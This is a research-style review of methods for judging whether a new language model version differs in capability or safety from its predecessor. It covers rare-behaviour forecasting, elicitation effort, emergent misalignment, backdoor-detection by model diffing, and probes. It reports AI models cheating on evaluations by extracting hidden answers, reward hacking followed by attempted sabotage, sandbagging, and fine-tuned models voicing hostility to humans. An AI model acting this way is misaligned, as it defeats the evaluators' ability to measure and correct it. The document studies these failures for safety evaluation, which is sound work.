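Similar methods can estimate abilities as well as failures. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to name 20 mathematical theorems in each of 30,000 separate requests per model. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematics databases. From the number of theorems that came up only a few times, they estimated how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers.

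| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total when theorems not yet named are included. Two models that named equally many theorems could also have different estimated totals, if one kept repeating the same names and the other named many theorems only once.

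The estimated totals are unconvincing measures of what the models know. The researchers estimated 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,331 for a Llama model with only 3 billion weights. It is much more likely that Claude tended to repeat the same famous examples than that it knows fewer theorems. Clearer instructions and longer lists also raised the totals, so the method estimates what a particular prompt would eventually bring out. In tests on held-back answers, the method predicted accurately for up to three times as many answers as it had seen, but the totals extrapolate to 100 times as many. The researchers also note that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it.

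### Forecasting rare behavior

Good–Turing estimates treat each behavior as either seen or unseen. Evaluators of language models can do better, because they can measure how likely a model was to do something it didn't do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that a given prompt will produce a given behavior. A model might refuse a harmful request every time an evaluator tries it and still have a one-in-a-million chance of answering. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful reply without waiting for it to happen.

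A few prompts are usually much more likely than the rest to produce a harmful output, so the worst prompt found gets worse as people try more of them. Jones and colleagues found that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the worst prompt's chance of producing a harmful output often shrinks by about the same factor. Their method fits this pattern to the ten most dangerous prompts in the evaluation and extrapolates it to larger numbers of prompts.

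Suppose that the worst of 100 prompts has a 1-in-a-million chance of working on each of two models, the reference model A and the new version B. For the worst of 1,000 prompts, the chance is 3 in a million on A and 100 in a million on B. An ordinary test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly give both models a perfect safety score, but their forecasts are very different.

| Number of prompts | Worst prompt's chance, model A | Worst prompt's chance, model B |
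|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.0003% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.0009% | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.002% | 1.7% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 0.006% | 6.5% |

This makes the method useful for comparing versions that both score zero on a test. Jones and colleagues tested it on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. A simpler method, which assumed a bell curve for all the prompts, underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

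A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is much more informative than a score of zero for both models. The longest extrapolations covered a factor of about 1,000. Going from 1,000 test prompts to 1.2 billion real ones would take a factor of more than a million, and nobody has checked whether the pattern holds that far out. Most of the experiments also measured the chance of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes less compute than checking for any useful answer.

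The forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adapt their requests to the model, and that people may use a new model in new ways because of what it can do. An evaluator also has to name the behavior in advance. The method would have worked for a harmful request that somebody thought of testing, but Anthropic could not have used it to foresee that Claude would be able to name the author of an anonymous column.

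### Counting neurons instead of prompts

Software developers often measure how much of their code the tests run, since a line that no test has run could contain any kind of mistake. This measure is useless for a neural network because nearly all of the program's lines run on every input. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (its small computing units) that at least one test has activated above a chosen level.

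Later work gave testers little reason to rely on neuron coverage. In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues deliberately raised neuron coverage when generating tests for image models. The tests with higher coverage found fewer errors, and their images looked less natural. More basically, activating each neuron once shows little about how neurons act together, and even 100 neurons can be active or inactive in 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. A model could use the same neurons for English and Welsh in different combinations, so an English test might reach full coverage without revealing anything about how the model handles Welsh. Code coverage has a similar weakness, since a program can run every line correctly and still fail when two features interact, but each line of code at least has a definite function that a programmer can check.

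### Typical use and capability

A company can put an upper limit on how often two versions differ in typical use by drawing fresh prompts from recent traffic, running both versions on them and using a judge that catches the differences that matter. If it finds no important difference in 10,000 conversations, it can reasonably claim that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 ordinary conversations differ in an important way. This would be good evidence that customers won't notice a drop in quality or a sharp rise in refusals. Good–Turing methods extend the claim to tests that do find differences. A service with a few very common questions can test all of them.

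This kind of limit is of very little use for judging dangerous capabilities, because people who want them don't pick their prompts at random. Suppose one conversation in 10 million is a serious attempt to get help with a cyberattack, and that these attempts always failed with the old version but always succeed with the new one. A random test of 10,000 conversations has a 0.1% chance of including one. At 1.2 billion conversations a week, 120 attempts would succeed each week.

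The company can fix this for cyberattacks by testing many cyberattack prompts. A similar statistical argument about capabilities in general would require sampling from a collection of all abilities, which doesn't exist. The automated search by Lu and colleagues comes closest, but it was still finding new tasks when it stopped, and the tasks it found depended on which model generated them.

A coverage argument about capability would therefore need a basis other than random sampling. It could, for example, rely on a limit on how much an update can change a model, just as the W-method relies on an assumed number of extra states. Neuron coverage doesn't provide such a limit, and I know of no test score that does.

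A more practical option is to list the abilities that could cause serious harm and test both versions on every one. Differences in harmless abilities, such as writing Welsh poetry, would then not matter. No number of tests can show that the list is complete, which remains a matter of judgment, and users have repeatedly found abilities that nobody had thought to list. But claiming that the list is complete is a much smaller claim than full equivalence, and outside experts can examine the list and argue about what is missing. When a model fails a test for a listed ability, the failure is evidence that it lacks the ability only if the evaluators tried hard enough to make it succeed.

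## How much elicitation effort would be enough?

Evaluators who fail to get a dangerous result out of a model can conclude that no user will get it either if they tried at least as hard as any user will, with as much skill, money and time. A company could extend this argument to a new version of the model. If its evaluators pushed both versions as far as any user could and reached the same limits, the company could call the two versions equivalent for everyone likely to use them. This claim is weaker than equal capability under any elicitation, because it ignores efforts that nobody will make, but it would be enough for most safety decisions.

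### Sorting a model's failures

In 2024 METR published guidelines for evaluators who can't do all the possible elicitation themselves. The aim is to estimate what a moderate amount of further work would bring out of a model. The evaluators need two sets of tasks, a development suite to practice on and a test suite for the final score. They then work as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model at least enough that it follows instructions and uses tools, and give it the best available scaffold.
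2. Run it on the development suite, read the failed runs and fix the most important causes. Stop when no major cause remains, or when new kinds of failure keep appearing after the top five are gone.
3. Run it on the test suite. If a failure has an easy fix, repair it or count the run as a success. Leave the other failures as they are.
4. Write a report that explains why the model failed where it did.

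METR calls a failure "spurious" if a small fix would remove it on nearly any task. Examples include the model refusing on ethical grounds or a bug cutting off the instructions. A failure is "real" if it has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. METR also describes "tradeoffs", where a fix for one task would cause problems on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could lead to mistakes on other tasks.

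Sorting failures by cause can distinguish two models with the same score. Suppose models A and B each solve 20 of 100 tasks. All of A's failures are real, but B refused 30 of the tasks it failed. Fine-tuning easily removes most refusals, so evaluators who count the refusals as successes would score B at 50.

METR's guidelines have evaluators declare at the end that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and that their safety margin (an allowance for gains from later elicitation) is large enough. METR concedes in a footnote that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that greatly improves the results within a week. Evaluators only have to vouch that no known method would predictably do this, which is too weak a claim to support the argument from effort. METR also called the guidelines informed guesses, and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

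### What a failed attempt proves

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for how much a failed attempt should change an evaluator's mind. Let q₁ be the chance that the evaluator's procedure gets a harmful result from a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it gets one from a safe model. A failure multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

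Suppose the evaluator initially thinks the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a single failure cuts the chance that it is dangerous to 10%. With a fixed list of prompts, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of working on a dangerous model and a 1-in-2,000 chance on a safe one, it would take about 4,400 failures in a row to provide as much evidence. But if q₀ is 85%, perhaps because the prompts give away part of the answer, one failure leaves a 40% chance that the model is dangerous.

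Nobody knows q₁ for a naturally hidden ability, but evaluators can estimate it with password-locked models. METR suggests running the whole evaluation on a locked model and checking that the lock doesn't lower the final score. Password locks may be easier to undo than natural ones, so this estimate of q₁ is probably too high.

### Standing in for real users

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how a developer can use a "bounding adversary", a person or team at least as dangerous as the people it stands in for. Suppose a company worries about lone terrorists and hires 100 full-time contractors to attack its model. The contractors probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try, and each is probably more skilled. If the contractors fail, outsiders can check whether that is reassuring by comparing the two groups' labor and skill.

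But the model's ordinary users far outnumber the contractors and may find tricks the contractors miss. Most users have no bad intentions, but some publish their tricks, which terrorists can then use. Redwood responds that the contractors can read the same publications, so they stay ahead of the terrorists. That works only if the company repeats the evaluation as new tricks come out, because on release day nobody has published any for the new version.

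### Equal at $10, unequal at $1,000

Two models that match at one level of effort can differ a lot at another. The invented figures below assume that each tenfold increase in spending per task adds 10 points to model A's score and 25 to model B's.

| Spending per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20% | 20% |
| $100 | 30% | 45% |
| $1,000 | 40% | 70% |

An evaluator who tested only at $10 per task would call these models equal, but that is just where their curves cross. At $3, A would score about 15% and B about 7%. A 20-point safety margin would cover A's performance at $1,000, but B would exceed it by 30 points.

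Real models behave somewhat like this. AISI found that each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of points to the success rate on its cyberattack tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. These long runs cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60, so a criminal group could easily spend a hundred times as much on one target.

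Newer models gain more from a higher token limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates models' time horizons on cyber tasks at a success rate of 80%, instead of METR's 50%. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Older models gained less, so the gap between old and new models widened as the limit rose.

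Similar gaps show up outside cybersecurity. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) tested four models on three reasoning benchmarks with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens, and the models' ranking changed with the limit on all three. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), increasing the reasoning setting from low to high raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on a set of general agent tasks from 32.3% to 55.9%, but raised GPT-5.4's only from 57.8% to 60.2%.

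A tie is more convincing if both models' scores have leveled off as they use more tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) checked for this on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, counting a score as level if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one point. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, all six models leveled off within the usual limit of 16,000 tokens. On AISI's short cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early while newer ones mostly kept improving, though this test had only 12 problems.

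Even a flat curve shows only that spending more in one particular way has stopped helping. McFadyen and colleagues used a single simple scaffold, and they warn that the curve might start rising again with a better one. The Minecraft run described earlier cost $520, but a single agent given $520 might never have produced the same result.

### Equal effort or best effort

Evaluators can give both models the same prompts, scaffold and budget, or they can tune the set-up for each model until its results stop improving. To track progress between model generations, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. Matching budgets prevents a company from making one model look better by spending more on it.

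However, the same budget can suit one model better than another. When McFadyen and colleagues split a fixed number of tokens across ten short attempts instead of one long one, average success on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, rose from 42% to 61%. Newer models generally gained less, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse with ten attempts than with one. The choice between long and short runs therefore affects how an old model compares with its successor.

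Researchers who compare ways of training neural networks have the same problem, because their results depend on how carefully they tune each method. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) argues that tuning has to count as part of the method. It also calls tuning effort nearly impossible to measure, since a researcher who tries 1,000 methods and keeps one that works "without much tuning" may already have done the tuning through that search. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) plots performance against the amount of tuning, with confidence bands, so readers can compare models at a given tuning budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) similarly rates each finished AI system separately at each token budget.

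For safety, best effort matters more, because attackers will use whatever works. But more tokens don't always help. In the study by Guedes de Souza and Panisson, models did worse on 3% to 19% of the questions when given a larger token limit. Evaluators therefore have to look for the best setting instead of just picking the highest.

A company that claims its new version is no more capable than the old one needs a lower limit on the old model's ability and an upper limit on the new one's. The lower limit is easy to set because anything anyone has done with the old model counts, but the upper limit takes work, so most of the elicitation effort should go into the new version. If both models score 40% and the evaluators allow 10 points for what they may have missed in the new one, they can claim only that the new model is at most 10 points better.

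### The reference model's head start

When a new version comes out, only its developer has tested it. Users have often had months to find out what the old version can do, and they have shared prompts, built scaffolds and learned which tasks it handles badly.

In the invented example, suppose users have worked on A for months and now get 40%, a score evaluators must spend $1,000 per task to reach. The company spends $10 per task on B before release and gets 20%. B looks half as good as A, but it will reach 70% once users put in the same work. Even a tie on release day would suggest that B is ahead, because A's score reflects much more work.

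Suppose the evaluators' prompts, refined over months on A, would bring out a hidden ability 90% of the time if A had it, but only 30% of the time if B had it. Suppose also that the false alarm rate is 10% for both models, and that each is initially 50% likely to have the ability. If the prompts bring out the ability in neither model, Kaur's formula gives a 10% chance that A has it and a 44% chance that B does.

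Developers advise customers to rework their prompts for a new model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells them to treat GPT-5.5 as "a new model family to tune for" and not to carry over every instruction from older prompts. Those prompts often spell out each step because earlier models needed the help, but doing so with GPT-5.5 can make the answers worse.

Tuning a scaffold to one model can also improve that model's performance. In *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), one model repeatedly revised the scaffold of another, whose weights stayed fixed. After six rounds, the second model solved 41% of new software tasks, up from 34%.

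Elicitation work done for one model helps other models to varying degrees. In *Harness^2* (2026), a scaffold tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash added 6.4 points to Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on office tasks but only 0.3 points on coding. In *MemoHarness* (2026), a scaffold tuned with GPT-5.3-Codex raised that model's score by 8.4 points and six other models' scores by an average of 9.8. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company's attempts to adapt a prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku to Nova 2 Lite. None of the new prompts was clearly better than the original.

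The head start is therefore probably smaller in practice than in the invented example. A company can shrink it further by testing the new model with every trick users have found for the old one. But this leaves out tricks that work only on the new model, which nobody has found yet.

Comparing the new version with the old model's original scores causes the opposite error. Evaluators got those scores with older methods, so the old model may look weaker than it is, and gains from better methods can be mistaken for gains in the model. The company should therefore retest the old model with current methods. It should also test the new version again some months after release, as METR suggests, to check whether its estimate of later gains was right.

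### Where the argument weakens

Better scaffolds and falling prices can both make an old assessment outdated. If tokens become ten times cheaper, a person with $100 per task can buy what used to cost $1,000. In the invented example, this raises A from 30% to 40% and B from 45% to 70%, so the gap between two models that a company tested on the same day can grow without any change to either. Redwood Research recommends evaluating a model under fixed conditions and repeating the evaluation as conditions change. The company can then add safeguards or withdraw the model if the results get worse.

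A developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, because anyone who has a copy can keep it and fine-tune it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore concludes that developers of open models should do their elicitation testing before release. Redwood doubts that a developer could find a bounding adversary for the whole machine learning research community. Even thorough testing can't include elicitation methods that don't exist yet.

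Evaluators can at least state which attackers their tests are meant to represent. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes that they decide in advance how skilled, organized and well funded those attackers are, and match their effort accordingly. It warns that tests on a trivial budget may systematically underestimate what well-funded attackers could do. The European Union's code of practice also asks developers to match the abilities of potential misusers, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy that ties elicitation to attackers' resources, but notes that the policy doesn't specify those resources.

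The argument is also weaker for tasks that people can't demonstrate well. Fine-tuning on human examples teaches a model to work as people do, which may not be its best approach. Redwood points out that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, check their scores about eight times as often as human experts do. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem only where people can check the results. For example, nobody can demonstrate how to name the author of an anonymous column from its style, but evaluators can easily check the answer. They can't demonstrate well how to persuade a government minister or run a company for a year, and they can't check thousands of attempts at these tasks either.

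The argument also fails if a model performs below its ability when tested. AISI has found that models can sometimes do this when prompted to.

### Thresholds instead of equivalence

A company can set a level of ability that would be dangerous and show that the new version falls below it, without comparing the two models. If the old model is also below that level, the same safety decision can apply to both, even if one is much better than the other.

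This still requires an upper limit on the new version's ability, but the limit can be much less precise. Suppose the company in the invented example sets the threshold at 80%. At $1,000 per task, both models fall below it, so the company doesn't need to explain the 30-point gap between them. But if the trend continues, B will reach 80% at about $2,500 per task, while A would need $10 million. The company should therefore report which side of the threshold each model is on and how much more effort each would need to reach it.

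In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. The measurements were poor because Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. When METR left out those runs, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

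METR considered none of these numbers reliable. It still judged that Sol was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, because other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. METR had in effect gone back to comparing models, but a rough comparison was enough because it thought the threshold was far away.

Small differences in effort matter more near a threshold. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If the threshold is 20%, the model would be below it at the lower token limit and above it at the higher one. Two versions that both score 5% with 2 million tokens could also fall on opposite sides of the threshold with 50 million.

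## Can training records or a model's internals show what tests miss?

Unlike outside testers, a company that compares two versions of its own model knows how it made the new one and can read the weights of both. Either kind of evidence might reveal an ability that no one thought to test for, because neither depends on someone thinking of the right prompt.

### What the training record shows

The table orders five ways of making a new version by how much a company can conclude before it runs any test.

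| How the company made the new version | What it can conclude without tests | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the same weights | Every capability is the same, even after fine-tuning | Settings, tools and filters around the model |
| Stored the same weights less precisely | The copy has learned nothing new | Close calls, including some refusals |
| Fine-tuned the old version lightly | Most of its knowledge comes from the old version | Its conduct, possibly on any subject |
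| Ran new reinforcement learning | Which tasks and rewards the model trained on | Skills and conduct |
| Pretrained a new model | Very little | Everything |

Full equivalence is easy to establish only when two models have identical weights. Two services that run the same weights with the same settings do the same calculation on every prompt, so they give every possible reply the same probability. If someone fine-tunes both copies in the same way, the results match too. The match covers every ability, including writing Welsh, carrying out cyberattacks and abilities that nobody has named. A company can check for identical weights in minutes by comparing hashes of the two files, which are short fingerprints that would almost certainly differ if a single weight did.

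"Same settings" has to include everything that shapes a reply, such as the temperature, hidden instructions, tools and filters. A model that gains a web browser can do new things even though its weights haven't changed. Different hardware also causes the small variations described earlier.

When a company rounds a model's weights to save memory, it adds no training data, so the copy can't have learned a language that the original lacks. The company can then reasonably claim that the copy is no more capable, unless somebody trained the original so that rounding would switch on a hidden behavior. The claim that the copy is equally safe is harder to defend. In Singh's comparisons, compressed models and their originals typically disagreed on 12% of questions, and they could easily disagree on a request that the original only just refuses.

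The record of a light fine-tune is a list of examples that the company can read. If the list contains no virology, the training probably didn't teach the model virology, although it may have made old knowledge easier to reach. Reinforcement learning records are less informative, because the model generates its own examples and may find an unintended way to earn the rewards. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes an Anthropic model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and later attempted sabotage when Anthropic used it on a real codebase for safety research.

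Even a small, narrow change in training, such as light fine-tuning, may change the model in large or broad ways.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail badly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not requested and the answers did not mention. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the study's publisher, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

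*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) also describes two control models. One learned from secure code. The other learned from the same insecure answers as the misaligned model, but the users in its examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither control became broadly misaligned in the original tests. Because the second control and the misaligned model trained on identical answers, the amount of training can't explain why only one became misaligned. The most likely explanation is that insecure code implies a malicious author unless the user asked for it for a legitimate reason.

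In one account, described in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect spreads because a general tendency to behave badly seems to fit the training examples better, and to be more stable, than a tendency to behave badly only in code. Other subjects produce the effect too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models narrowly fine-tuned on medicine, finance or sports gave misaligned replies to 27% to 35% of prompts outside their training subject.

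The standard questions would catch a model like Betley's, but Dubiński and colleagues built models that pass them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original on TruthfulQA. When the researchers changed "How do I make a quick buck?" to ask about the maritime industry, 4.3% of the answers were misaligned, as were 8.7% of the answers to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip.

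Training on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations gave a similar result. Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. When the questions came with an added instruction to put the answer in a code template, 25% were misaligned.

Training records can help here, because a tester who had read the recipes would know to ask about fish. But the connection between training data and behavior is not always so easy to see. One experiment trained a model on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that each match a detail of Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. None of the 90 looks harmful alone. When a question asked for the same format as the 90 answers, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time.

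The researchers then tried a known remedy, repeating the training with the standing instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to explain the odd answers away. Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler without that instruction and nearly always did with it. But they also did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Few people reading the training record would have thought to test the opposite instruction.

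In the most recent follow-up, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested the 104 resulting models for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They left out test questions on the same topic as the training data. They measured each change as a share of the largest possible increase in bad behavior, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5.

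The same 13 datasets changed Ministral-3-14B by an average of 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B by 0.001. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers barely changed. Part of Ministral's change may be lost ability, since it also dropped 6.7 points on capability tests. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B changed so little because their fine-tuning method could adjust the attention part of only 16 of its 64 layers. A company could not have predicted from the training data alone how much each model would change.

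They also compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions from the original study. In 68% of the pairs, at least one kind of behavior differed by more than 0.2. The median of the largest difference in each pair was 0.28, compared with 0.07 when they measured the same model twice with different samples of questions. The exact figures are uncertain because they trained each model only once and relied on other models to judge the replies. Still, the gap between 0.28 and 0.07 is hard to explain by noise in the test questions.

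### Comparing the insides of two models

Model diffing compares the internals of two models to find out what changed. As a model reads a text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. The simplest method runs ordinary text through both models, subtracts one set of activations from the other and averages the differences. It then uses the part of the model that normally picks the next token to translate the average into a ranked list of words. If fine-tuning taught a model to bring up whales, "whale" may come near the top of the list even though the text was about something else.

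A crosscoder gives a more detailed picture. It is a separate network that learns one shared dictionary of features, patterns that often stand for a recognizable concept, for both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used one as follows:

1. Run the same text through both models and record 100 million matching pairs of activations.
2. Train the crosscoder to rebuild both models' activations from a dictionary of 131,072 features, using about 200 at a time. Each feature has one direction in A's activations and another in B's.
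3. Compare the lengths of the two directions. A feature with length 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B belongs almost entirely to A, so it is a candidate difference.
4. Read the texts that activate each candidate, then strengthen or weaken the feature inside the model and see whether its replies change.

Training favors features that both models share, because those help rebuild both sets of activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model alone. On artificial data with 102 known differences, this method found more of them but usually also raised more false alarms.

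The researchers then compared Llama-3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B. The crosscoder found a feature in Qwen for the positions of the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American superiority. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened its Communist Party feature and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Earlier research had led them to expect political features like these. But when they compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature they had not known about, which controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made GPT-OSS refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

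Diffing can find differences that nobody was looking for, but it is a poor way to show that there are none. Most of the features it flagged did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior, and repeated runs found different features. All five runs found the Communist Party feature, four found the American one, and only two or three found narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan.

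The standard crosscoder also had trouble comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the comparison a company needs after an update. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) changed the training to favor features that differ between the two models. Across ten models with planted changes, including emergent misalignment, this version reliably found features that caused the new behavior. It did about as well as methods that use no feature dictionary.

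In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested how often diffing raises a false alarm. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and looked for them by comparing weights, activations and outputs. For each backdoor, they also trained a harmless control on the same prompts, including the trigger phrase, but with normal answers. Their best method, which compares weights, put a word describing the backdoor among its top ten words in 11 of 12 set-ups, but this score assumes the researcher already knows which word to look for.

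Another of their methods searches for the trigger phrase itself. It would have looked successful without the harmless controls, where it ranked the phrase just as high. It had detected that the phrase was in the fine-tuning data, which is no evidence that the phrase has any effect.

Comparisons of outputs or activations on ordinary text largely missed backdoors in models that had also learned to act like the original whenever the trigger was absent. Comparing weights still worked on those models, but weights can differ without any change in behavior. For example, reordering the units in a layer and adjusting the connections to match makes the weights look different but leaves every reply the same.

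These experiments may still overstate how well diffing works. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They tuned the seven training methods they used so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then asked an "activation oracle", a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, to help identify each quirk.

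This worked 41.1% of the time on average, but 16.3% of the time on models that had learned a quirk by imitating one of the 61. The rate was 10.8% when the researchers mixed the quirk into the developer's own later-stage training data, which is closest to how a quirk would get into a commercial model.

Kaur's formula gives the chance that an update added a hidden quirk when the tool finds nothing. Suppose the evaluator starts at even odds that it did, and the tool never raises a false alarm. If the tool catches 41% of quirks, finding nothing lowers the chance to 37%. If it catches 11%, the chance is still 47%. These detection rates come from models with about a billion weights and may not hold for much larger ones.

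### What a probe can measure

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and checks for a particular internal state. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), Choo, Song and colleagues trained probes on 1,600 labeled requests to predict whether a request needs outside information, processing such as arithmetic, or an action in the world. On four open models, the probes got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of new requests. The models did much worse when the researchers asked them to classify the requests.

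Srivastava proves that a probe could help with the hidden-condition problem described earlier. In that example, a tester who only reads replies needs about 300,000 test prompts to be likely to meet the condition once, and would need 300 million if the condition were a thousand times rarer in the test. A tester with a probe can run a sample of real prompts through the model and count how often the probe fires, so the condition's rarity in the test doesn't matter.

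The tester has to correct for the probe's mistakes. Suppose it fires on 90% of prompts that meet the condition and does not fire on 95% of those that don't. Srivastava defines the probe's quality, γ, as the sum of those two rates minus one, here 0.85. If the condition holds for a share *p* of real prompts, the probe fires on a share *q* = 0.85*p* + 0.05. Solving for *p* gives (*q* − 0.05)/0.85, so a probe that fires on 13.5% of prompts indicates a true share of 10%. By a standard statistical bound, about 1,000 real prompts are enough to estimate the true share to within 5 points with 95% confidence.

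The theorem also gives a way to estimate the average harm in real use. Getting within an error *r* with probability at least 1 − η requires 18/(γ²*r*²) × ln(12/η) real prompts and the same number of test prompts. With γ = 0.85 and both *r* and η at 0.05, that is about 55,000 of each. A poor probe, with γ = 0.2, requires about 18 times as many.

However, this part of the proof contains a mistake. To correct the harm rates for the probe's errors, Srivastava uses a formula that leaves out how often the probe fires. If the model in the example always does harm when the condition holds and never otherwise, the true risk is 10%, but the formula gives about 1.5%, however many samples the tester collects. The estimate of how often the condition holds doesn't have this problem.

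Much of the saving also comes from having real prompts. Without a probe, someone who could score the replies to about 740 of them could measure average harm to within 5 points. A probe is therefore most useful where the replies don't show the harm, for example when a program has a flaw that will only matter months later.

The theorem also assumes that the hidden state is a simple yes or no and that the tester knows the probe's error rates on real prompts. A mistake in those rates can create a false alarm. If the probe in the example actually flags 10% of harmless prompts, the tester will estimate that the condition holds for about 6% of real prompts even when it never does. Measuring the error rates requires examples with known answers. Nobody has those for an ability that nobody has thought of, so a probe can't find unknown differences. Fine-tuning may also shift the activations, so a company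 would have to recheck the old version's probe on the new one.

### Proving that two networks agree

A formal proof could rule out differences, because it covers every input in a stated range, tested or not. The usual approach tracks the largest possible gap between two networks from layer to layer. Suppose one network multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by 0.53, and its rounded copy multiplies it by 0.5. Their results differ by at most 0.03. If the next layer doubles its input, the gap is at most 0.06, plus any error from rounding that layer. If the largest possible gap at the final layer is below the chosen tolerance, the two networks agree to within that tolerance on the whole range.

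These limits tend to become too loose in deep networks. If every layer could double the gap, 32 layers could multiply it about 4 billion times, although real errors mostly cancel. Proof tools get tighter limits by splitting the inputs into smaller ranges and checking which neurons can be active in each, but the number of cases grows very quickly. Around 2020, researchers proved that handwritten-digit recognition networks of up to a few thousand neurons agreed with their lower-precision copies, but generally only for images close to a given one. Language models are far larger, and their layers multiply activations by each other, which makes the gap harder to limit.

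Even a successful proof would need a very small tolerance. Suppose it showed that, after any text, two models' next-token probabilities differ by at most 0.1% in total. The chance that their replies diverge within 1,000 tokens could still be as high as 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Keeping that chance below 1% would require a tolerance of about 0.001%.

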